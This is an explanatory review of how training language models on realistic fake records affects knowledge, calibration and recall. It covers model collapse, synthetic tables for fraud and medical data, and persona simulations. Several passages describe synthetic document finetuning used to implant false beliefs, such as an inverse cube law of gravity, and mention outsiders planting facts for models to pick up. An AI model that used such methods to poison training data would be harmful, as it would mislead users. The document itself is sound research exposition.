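# Training language models on realistic fake records: effects on knowledge, calibration and the sense of what is real

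## What fake records are and how training on them changes a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to fit a huge collection of writing, and the weights then determine how the program responds to a question. Some of this training data may consist of fake records, which are realistic but invented items such as a customer profile with a plausible name and income, a card transaction, a biography of a fictional person, or a news article about a government decision that never happened.

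People make fake records for different reasons. A hospital may want a model that reflects its patients without sharing any patient's file, so it generates invented patients with similar statistics. Fake records can also help with rare events, such as an unusual type of fraud, where there may be too few real examples. Experimenters use invented people because nobody else has written about them. If a model can name the birthplace of someone they made up, the answer came from the data they trained it on. *MemoReason* (2026) applies the same reasoning to test documents, replacing real names with fictional ones under rules that keep each document coherent, to separate what a model reads from what it has memorized.

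Other researchers try to change what a model believes by training it on thousands of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. This method is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, describe it as the standard tool for setting a model's beliefs deliberately.

### Next-token training

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure looks up the token that actually follows and nudges the weights so that this token gets more probability next time. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as

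$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a text and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts. Suppose a document contains the words "bake the cake at 450°F". If the model gave "450" a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.7. The usual temperature is 350°F, but this appears nowhere in the calculation, which would run in the same way for a true sentence. There are no true/false labels in next-word training, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The model gets examples of fluent language and nothing else.

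A model can learn to favor correct answers even when wrong ones are equally common in its training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights put 59% there, measured against every error the generator could have produced. Smaller models showed no such preference. When one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a type of problem, the preference was absent at every size, although models did slightly favor the correct solution over a false rule of a different construction. Krestnikov had suspected that models favor truth because it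 compresses better, but both experiments designed to show this turned out to measure something else, so the cause remains unknown. These results come from tiny models doing algebra and arithmetic, but fake records that all agree with one another resemble the false rule much more than they resemble random errors.

### Three relations to the truth

Many fake records add new claims without contradicting anything the model has already learned. For example, a biography of an invented person doesn't conflict with any facts, because the person never existed.

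A fake document that gives 450°F as the oven temperature for cakes contradicts the recipes in the model's earlier training text, and further training has to overcome what the model learned from them. How hard this is depends on what the model has already learned as well as on whether the claim is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on false claims that ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. That date falls after the model's training text ended, so the model had learned little that contradicted the claim. Another claim, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicts much of what the model has learned about physics.

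A synthetic table of customers represents a population. Its rows don't describe real people and don't need to, but its proportions should be accurate, such as how many customers are over sixty and how often those customers miss a payment. These proportions can be wrong even when every row is plausible. Language models are poor at this kind of sampling by default. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the name "Avery" 40 times more often than it occurs in the US population.

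Synthetic text is not always fake. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a training set in which a model wrote the text but a real Wikipedia passage supports each fact to be memorized. Without such a check, the writing model's errors pass to the model that trains on its output, so fake records can get into a training set by accident.

### Training stages, adapters and probes

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, trains the model to predict the next token in bulk text and produces a base model. Mid-training continues on a smaller, selected body of text. Post-training then makes the model an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answers that a grader scores highly. Finetuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

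The effect of fake records depends on when they are added to training. Mixing them into pretraining or mid-training is closest to how a model acquires ordinary knowledge, but researchers must then repeat post-training after every change to the documents before they can see its effect. They therefore usually finetune the finished assistant instead, and Nutter and colleagues attribute some of the damage they observe to this shortcut.

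Most of these experiments use an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has sixteen columns and $A$ has sixteen rows, together they hold about 131,000. Training takes little compute, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

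Researchers use linear probes to examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and classifies the sentence, for instance as true or false, by whether the sum passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on sentences whose truth they know, then apply the probe to new ones.

It is a little surprising that this works, since training contains no truth labels. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that tracks whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore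 better predict the rest. The paper describes a test of this idea on a very small model whose training examples each contained two facts, either both correct or both random. The model first memorized the facts and only later developed activations that a linear probe could separate into true and false.

In that experiment, "true" meant whatever the training data usually paired with a given subject. A probe may therefore detect agreement with most of the training text. That agreement is a good proxy for truth until someone adds enough fake records to change which claims are most common.

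### Belief

Experimenters say a model believes a claim if it is disposed to answer and act consistently as if the claim were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief.

A single answer of "450°F" is weak evidence that a model believes the figure, since it may be repeating a sentence. The evidence is stronger if the model also sets a smart oven to 450°F when asked to write the oven's code, and keeps to the figure when a critic objects. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact, one that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, behaves like ordinary knowledge. They examine whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether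 the fact survives challenge, and how the model represents it internally. These results can disagree. For example, their model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it.

The word "belief" is useful for describing a model only if the model's answers are consistent enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them screening for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate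 for weaker models, which matters because many experiments with fake records use small models.

A strong belief can also be unstable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate how often a model keeps a belief when it considers that belief together with each of the other statements it does not reject. The belief's strength on its own explained less than half of the variation in this measure. Among equally strong beliefs, the less stable ones generally shifted more when a user challenged them.

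The behavioral definition leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human believing, and it implies nothing about consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the term "quasi-belief" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the definition is the one some philosophers give for belief itself, without the claim that this is what belief really is. Role-play poses a more practical problem, because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to act a part. A few answers will not show whether training changed a model's belief or taught it a part to play.

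### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting: over all the days on which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70%. Formally, if $S$ is the confidence in an answer and $C$ equals 1 when the answer is correct, perfect calibration means

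$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, by asking it to state a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. These measures may differ, so a calibration result applies only to the measure used.

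The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $m$, with $n_m$ answers, they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and then average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers that fall into two confidence bins. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Comparing overall confidence (78%) with overall accuracy (71%) would give a gap of only 0.07, because the underconfidence in the second bin partly cancels the overconfidence in the first.

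Calibration tends to be good after pretraining and worse after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts that show this for OpenAI's GPT-4. Hu and colleagues surveyed the reports on later major models and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most current assistants therefore have no official baseline against which to measure the effect of fake records on calibration.

### Properties that come apart

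A calibrated model can be wrong nearly all the time. If it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, even though any date it guesses will almost always be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a more general result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They showed that a calibrated pretrained model must produce false statements about arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, at a rate roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. An invented biography consists almost entirely of arbitrary facts. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it no longer predicts text well.

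Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model guesses. OpenAI reports that o4-mini correctly answered 24% of a set of short factual questions, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half.

A model is honest when it says what it believes, even if the belief is false. A model with an implanted belief in 450°F is therefore honest but wrong when it gives that figure. In role-play, a model can say things it doesn't believe, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether a model in character believes its lines. An average like the expected calibration error (ECE) is of little help in detecting a single implanted fact, because if one confident answer in a thousand changes from right to wrong, the ECE changes by at most 0.001.

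A model may also keep most of its abilities but become worse at telling real things from fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures this as the average probability the model gives to real things being real, minus the average it gives to fictional things being real. Using a similar measure, Nutter and colleagues found that SDF on a finished assistant cut the gap from 87 points to 31, while the average score on capability tests fell only from 81 to 75. They call this reality drift.

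No single score will therefore describe what fake records do to a model, and each case calls for answers to four questions:

- What does the model assert after training, in direct answers and in tasks where the claim matters only indirectly?
- How confident is it, and does that confidence match its accuracy?
- What happens to beliefs that have nothing to do with the records, including beliefs about what is real?
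- How easily does a planted fact, a false claim that an outsider puts where a model may pick it up, take hold?

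## Synthetic tables of people and transactions

A model trained on a synthetic table learns the table's proportions, and errors in these mainly affect how confident the model is.

Many of the studies concern tabular classifiers, which are far smaller than language models. A tabular classifier takes one row of a table and returns a probability, such as a 3% chance that a payment is fraudulent. That probability is its only "belief", so the tests for belief depth and reality drift don't apply to it. In other studies, language models either train on generated records or write them.

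### How people make the records

Synthetic payments usually come from simulators. PaySim, a 2016 simulator of mobile money, produced a dataset covering 31 days, with over 6 million transactions, about 8,000 of them fraudulent. Its developers modeled the simulated users on a confidential real dataset. *Anti-Money Laundering Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025) still criticizes PaySim's data because the average account makes too few payments in a month, an error that appears only when someone counts the rows per account.

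*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate simulator called AMLworld. Its simulated people, companies and banks pay salaries, buy supplies and collect pensions at frequencies drawn from public statistics. Some of the people earn money from smuggling, extortion or other crimes and try to disguise its source. The program tracks all criminal money through later payments, so it can label each transaction correctly. Real banks cannot do this because most laundering goes undetected.

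A second method fits a generative model to a real table and then draws new rows from it. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) used CTGAN, which trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real rows. This method needs no theory of how patients fall ill, but the generator may miss parts of the population. They give the example of a generator of hospital records that produces many old patients and hardly any young ones.

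Language models can write records without a real table to work from. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas, or profiles of invented Americans. They varied how much of each profile the model wrote. The simplest profiles contained only age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data. In the second type, a model added facts such as income and occupation, choosing from fixed categories. The third type also included political affiliation and leisure preferences, and in the last the model wrote a free-form description of the person.

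Whether a synthetic table is good enough depends on its use. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) distinguishes between sharing a stand-in for private data, adding examples to train a better model, and adding data to make a statistical estimate less noisy. A table might work for testing a hospital's software but be a poor basis for estimating how many patients respond to a drug.

### Rare cases vanish

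Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disorder, and a generator that has learned this rate exactly writes a table of 1,000 patients. Each row lacks the disorder with probability 0.999, so the chance that the whole table lacks it is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A classifier trained on a synthetic table with no cases of a rare disorder may confidently diagnose something else in patients who have it. If the disorder affects one person in 1,000, a table of 5,000 rows would lack it only 0.7% of the time, so a larger table solves the problem as long as the generator produces cases at the right rate.

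The loss becomes permanent when someone repeatedly fits a new generator to the previous one's table, because later generators have no examples of a type that has dropped out. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as the degeneration of successive models that train on the output of earlier ones. The models lose rare cases in the early stage. By the late stage, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

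Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens when each generator simply copies the frequencies in the previous table. For a rare type, the chance that it has disappeared after $k$ rounds is approximately

$$e^{-np\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

For the disorder above, $np = 1$, and the chance of losing it is 37% after one round, 53% after two and 84% after ten. More common types last much longer. A type with 100 examples in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

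The disorder's average share over many repetitions of this experiment stays at 0.1%, because the runs where it is overrepresented offset those where it disappears. In the 16% of runs where it survives ten rounds, it makes up about 0.6% of the table on average, six times its true share. An analyst who sees only one run could therefore conclude that the disorder doesn't exist or greatly overestimate how common it is.

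A category can keep a stable count while its most typical members become rarer. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and its own output, some of which they had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had moved images of other items into the "bag" category and typical bags away from its center. If a patient table behaved in the same way, it could keep the right number of patients with a diagnosis while fewer and fewer of them had the usual symptoms.

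These losses probably don't affect all groups equally. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that marginalized communities and speakers of less-documented languages will be affected by model collapse earlier, because they are often in the sparse parts of the data.

### Spread shrinks

Numerical columns lose variety too. Suppose a generator models incomes with a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the $n$ incomes from their own mean. This average is smaller than it would be around the true mean, so the estimate is slightly too low on average, with an expected value of $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance.

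If someone now draws $n$ incomes from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them and repeats this $t$ times, the factor multiplies:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{variance after } t \text{ rounds}]}{\text{original variance}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 100 incomes and 50 rounds, this is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, so the standard deviation falls to about 78% of the original. If the mean has not moved, the share of people earning more than three original standard deviations above it falls from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 17,000.

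Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in each run still goes to zero. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor with an average of 1. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but applying both multiplies the variance by 0.75. The average across runs stays constant because a few runs have very large variances, while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks.

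This kind of shrinkage is slow. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before the spread disappears grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so a table with a million rows would need an enormous number of refits to lose its spread. When a model's output deteriorates within five or ten rounds, sampling noise is probably not the main cause. Shumailov and colleagues list two other possible sources of error: a model too simple to represent the data and a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit.

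### Replacing the real data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights. They first finetuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They then had it write a 64-token continuation for each passage in the training set, trained the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process. With none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they added back a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

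Later models produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, the continuation of a prompt about medieval church towers was a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Beam search may have made the drift worse. It looks for highly probable continuations, so the generated text favored common phrasing even before the next model trained on it.

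Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people don't normally delete old data when they generate more. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, from scratch on a collection of short children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones. A growing training set made entirely of generated stories still led to deterioration, although more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. The benefit came from keeping the first dataset, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written it.

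They also give a mathematical explanation for a simple case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output. If new data replace the old, every round adds a similar amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

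In their image experiment, a generator trained on real faces plus the generated ones added each round still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Its error also rose with each round, though much more slowly than when generated images replaced the real ones.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds, less comfortingly, that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can be enough to stop further improvement. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) explains that much of the conflict is about how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from one round to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on the mixture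 with one trained on real data alone. Both results can hold, since the error may stay bounded and still be higher than it would be with only real data.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but it also constructs models that collapse anyway.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, consider what happens when fresh real data keep arriving but nobody can tell them from generated data. They study repeated fitting of a normal distribution to everything collected so far. If $\alpha_t$ is the generated share of batch $t$, $n_t$ the size of the batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it, the fit converges to the truth exactly when

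$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the share of the pool that is new real data. Any fixed real share satisfies the condition, even 1% of each batch. Convergence matches the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, but above that it slows further as the generated share rises. Accumulation also limits the loss of spread described above. Starting from 100 real records, the expected variance never falls more than 2% below the true value, even if all later records are generated. With replacement, it is 39% below the true value after 50 rounds.

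This is reassuring for most synthetic tables, because a hospital that generates one table from its records and keeps the originals is not in a feedback loop. The hospital still has to get the proportions in that table right.

### Wrong base rates for payments

Fraud is rare, so developers often make it more common in synthetic data to give a classifier enough examples. *Machine Learning for Tangible Effects* (2023) describes a payment simulator that lets the designer set the ratio of fraudulent to normal transactions, which is useful for finding the ratio at which a detection method stops working. But a classifier's scores depend on the ratio in its training data, so they are wrong wherever the real ratio differs.

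Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a table in which 5% of payments are fraudulent, and it gives one payment a score of 50%. Without the payment's details, the odds of fraud are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A score of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, so the details raised the odds by a factor of 19.

Now suppose the same payment occurs at a bank where only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent. The odds start at 1 to 999, and the same details raise them to 19 to 999. The probability of fraud is therefore

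$$\frac{19}{19 + 999} \approx 1.9\%$$

In general, if $s$ is the score, $\pi$ the fraud rate in training and $\pi'$ the real rate, the corrected probability $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

This assumes that fraud looks the same in both places and differs only in frequency. At this bank, a payment would need a score of about 98% to have an even chance of being fraudulent.

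The synthetic datasets that Altman and colleagues compare show how far the training rate can vary. An older one contains only 2,340 transactions, and three in five are laundering. The laundering rates in their own six datasets range from 1 in 807 to 1 in 1,948. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, a score of 50% would have these meanings:

| Rate in the training data | Real probability behind a score of 50% |
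|---|---|
| 3 in 5 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 807 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,948 | 66% |

A classifier trained on too little fraud is underconfident, as the last row shows. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so tests of the ranking alone won't detect the error. An investigator who reviews the top hundred alerts might never notice it, but a bank that automatically blocks every payment scored above 50% would block many legitimate ones.

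Training can create the same distortion without any change to the table. Altman and colleagues gave laundering transactions extra weight in the loss, by a factor of six to eight for one group of models. A weight of seven has roughly the same effect on the scores as including each laundering transaction seven times, so a score of 50% would correspond to an actual laundering probability of about 12.5%.

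Correcting the scores requires the real rate of money laundering, which nobody knows. To check realism, Altman and colleagues compared how often two laundering patterns appeared in one of their datasets and in a study of 180 million transactions at an Italian bank. The two patterns made up about 1 in 21,000 transactions in each. The agreement is encouraging, but the bank study looked only for these two patterns and may have missed some instances of them.

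They also trained classifiers on datasets with more laundering and tested them on datasets with about half the rate. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of laundering that the classifier catches. On the small datasets, three transferred classifiers scored almost zero, compared with 16 to 27% for classifiers trained directly on the low-rate data. On the medium-sized datasets, the transferred classifiers scored 30 to 37%, better than those trained directly. The laundering rate changed by nearly the same factor in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The medium dataset with more laundering had about 35,000 laundering transactions and the small one only 3,600, which may be why classifiers trained on the small one transferred so badly.

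### Wrong proportions among invented people

When a language model writes a population of personas, nobody sets the base rates explicitly. Li and colleagues tested the consequences by asking language models to vote as such personas in US presidential elections, with 1,000 personas per state for each type of profile. Profiles made only from census data gave the results closest to the real ones. The more of a profile the model had written, the further the simulated vote moved left. In one 2024 simulation with Llama 3.1 70B, the Democrats won every state when the personas came from free-form descriptions. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, although the models had probably read about the results in training.

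The drift also appeared outside politics. Personas with more generated detail preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, liberal arts to science and engineering degrees, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real people's answers to compare these with, so the shift shows that the generated details affected the answers but not which answers are right. The descriptions also became more positive as the models wrote more.

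A more careful simulation can reduce political bias. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) found a strong Democratic bias when a single prompt contained the whole persona. A more elaborate procedure reduced it, but some bias remained on data the models had not seen, ranging from about 3% for GPT-4o to 15% for DeepSeek-V3.

Simulated results can correlate strongly with real ones and still contain large errors. The polling firm Verasight mentions an article in which a language model reproduced the state results of the 2020 election with a correlation above 0.9. Shifting every result by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation, so a simulation could score just as high after moving every state ten points toward one party, which might change the winner.

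In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) copied traits such as party, ideology, age, race and income from 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, so that they didn't have to invent people. For each set of traits, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo 30 times how warmly that person felt toward various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

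The overall averages were close to the human ones, but the relationships between traits and feelings were not. In regressions estimating how each trait was related to each feeling, 48% of the estimates differed significantly between the synthetic and human answers. In about a third of those cases the sign was reversed, so a trait that went with cooler feelings in the human answers could go with warmer ones in the synthetic answers.

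The synthetic answers also varied too little. On a measure of how much more people like their own party than the other one, the standard deviation was 31.4 among humans and 16.1 among synthetic respondents, so the synthetic answers lost about three quarters of the variance in one step. Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to 100 values would take about 130 rounds to lose as much, but the cause here is different because ChatGPT was not training on its own output. People who share a dozen traits still disagree for many reasons that the prompt leaves out, and the model's answers didn't reproduce that disagreement.

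Synthetic data with too little variation makes a researcher overconfident. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a survey would need for a 99% chance of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012. They got 33 people using the synthetic data and almost ten times as many using the human data. A researcher who planned a survey with the synthetic figure would probably miss the effect.

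These results come from a model that is several generations old, and repeating the same prompt three months later gave a different distribution of answers. Commercial interest has grown since then. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that Gallup has begun research on simulated respondents, while only 0.5 to 2% of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff compared 2,000 US adults with a matched synthetic sample. They found that the synthetic sample failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although other researchers submitted the questions.

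### Patient records treated as real

Van Breugel and colleagues measured what happens when an analyst treats a synthetic table as if it were real. Their six datasets included records of prostate cancer and Covid-19 patients, a census table and two artificial test problems. They trained one classifier on real data and another on synthetic data from CTGAN, then tested both on unseen real cases. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

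The average AUC was 0.927 with real training data and 0.889 with a single synthetic table. The drop was larger for the Covid-19 dataset, from 0.928 to 0.869. Accuracy in that dataset was also worse for most of the underrepresented patient groups examined, even where the overall result was similar.

An analyst who has only the synthetic table cannot see this drop, because any rows held back to test the classifier contain the same generator's mistakes. In a separate experiment on five of the datasets, testing on held-back synthetic rows gave an average AUC of 0.841, while the real figure was 0.738. On one artificial problem, this check gave 0.819 for a classifier that performed close to chance on real data. The check can also give a score that is too low, as it did for Covid-19.

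The check also led to the wrong choice of classifier. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, ranked first of seven on real prostate cancer data but fourth when tested on synthetic rows, behind more complex methods that were better at reproducing patterns specific to the generator.

The same problem affects simple statistics. Suppose a hospital estimates an average from $n$ patients, generates $n$ synthetic patients from the fitted model, and gives these to an analyst. The analyst's estimate contains random error from both the original sample and the synthetic one. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites the result that the variance of the analyst's estimate is twice that of an estimate from the real data. The usual formula for a confidence interval includes only one of the two errors, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about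 83% of the time.

Generating more rows makes this worse. With $10n$ synthetic patients, the formula gives a much narrower interval, but the error from the original $n$ patients remains, so the interval would contain the truth only about 45% of the time. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) found that an existing correction did not solve the problem for deep generative models, because as the data grow, estimates from these models approach the truth more slowly than the correction assumes.

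Van Breugel and colleagues propose generating several tables instead of one. They train the generator repeatedly from different random starting points, train a separate classifier on each table and average the predictions. Where the generators have learned different things about a sparse region of the data, such as a rare group, the classifiers disagree, and the analyst can see that the prediction is uncertain. A classifier trained on one table was often overconfident in these regions. With 20 tables, the average AUC on real data was 0.929, about the same as with real training data. Five tables gave 0.920.

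The tables must stay separate because merging them hides the disagreement. This method can't correct a mistake that all the generators share, which is one reason to also compare the result with real data. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an editors' panel, Hswen recommends that authors who use synthetic data in medical research disclose its use, compare it with relevant real data and validate it for the intended purpose. Because all the tables come from the same patient records, each one published may reveal a little more about those patients. A hospital that guarantees a fixed level of privacy therefore has to add more noise to each table when it publishes several.

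## Invented people and places as new knowledge

A model can learn the proportions of a synthetic table without remembering any individual row. In other experiments, researchers train a model on individual facts about an invented person or town and check whether it can recall them. These facts contradict nothing the model has learned, but learning them can damage what it knew about real places.

### Recall needs varied wording

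Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They chose these at random, except that the work city depended on the employer. A program turned each profile into a six-sentence biography, with one fact per sentence, and picked the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger "was born" on October 2, 1996 in one version of her biography and "came into this world" on that date in another.

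The researchers trained small language models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 invented people. They then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on questions about the other half. The people in the test had appeared only in the biographies, so the models had to draw the answers from there.

When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They had still memorized the text. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, they predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes over the data did not help. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order. With five wordings in a fixed order it was 41%, and with five random orders of the same six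 sentences it was 70%.

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find how early in a biography the model's activations identified the employer. With one fixed biography per person, the probe's accuracy stayed around 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, but a question contains only the person's name. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was a partial exception, and the models answered 33% of the questions about it. With five varied biographies, the probes could identify all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

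How well a model recalls facts about one person also depends on the other records it trained on. Models correctly answered more questions about people with only one biography when other people had several varied ones. Accuracy also rose when the questions about half of the people were part of the original training instead of a later stage, reaching 86.6% with one biography per person. One model may therefore be unable to recall a fact from a single document that another recalls easily, depending on what else they trained on.

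### Confident guesses about strangers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted these biographies to track how a model gains knowledge during training. Their standard model had 44 million weights and learned about 64,000 invented people. For each person, they reserved five of the 25 templates per fact for testing, so the model always had to complete a sentence it had not seen about that person.

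The measure of knowledge was the loss on the words that state a fact. A model that has learned only which universities exist, and not who attended them, can do no better than give each of the 200 universities in the dataset a probability of 1/200, which produces a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about individual people.

Training went through three phases. The model first learned which values were possible, which quickly brought the loss down to the level achievable without knowing facts about individuals. The loss then stayed at that level for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

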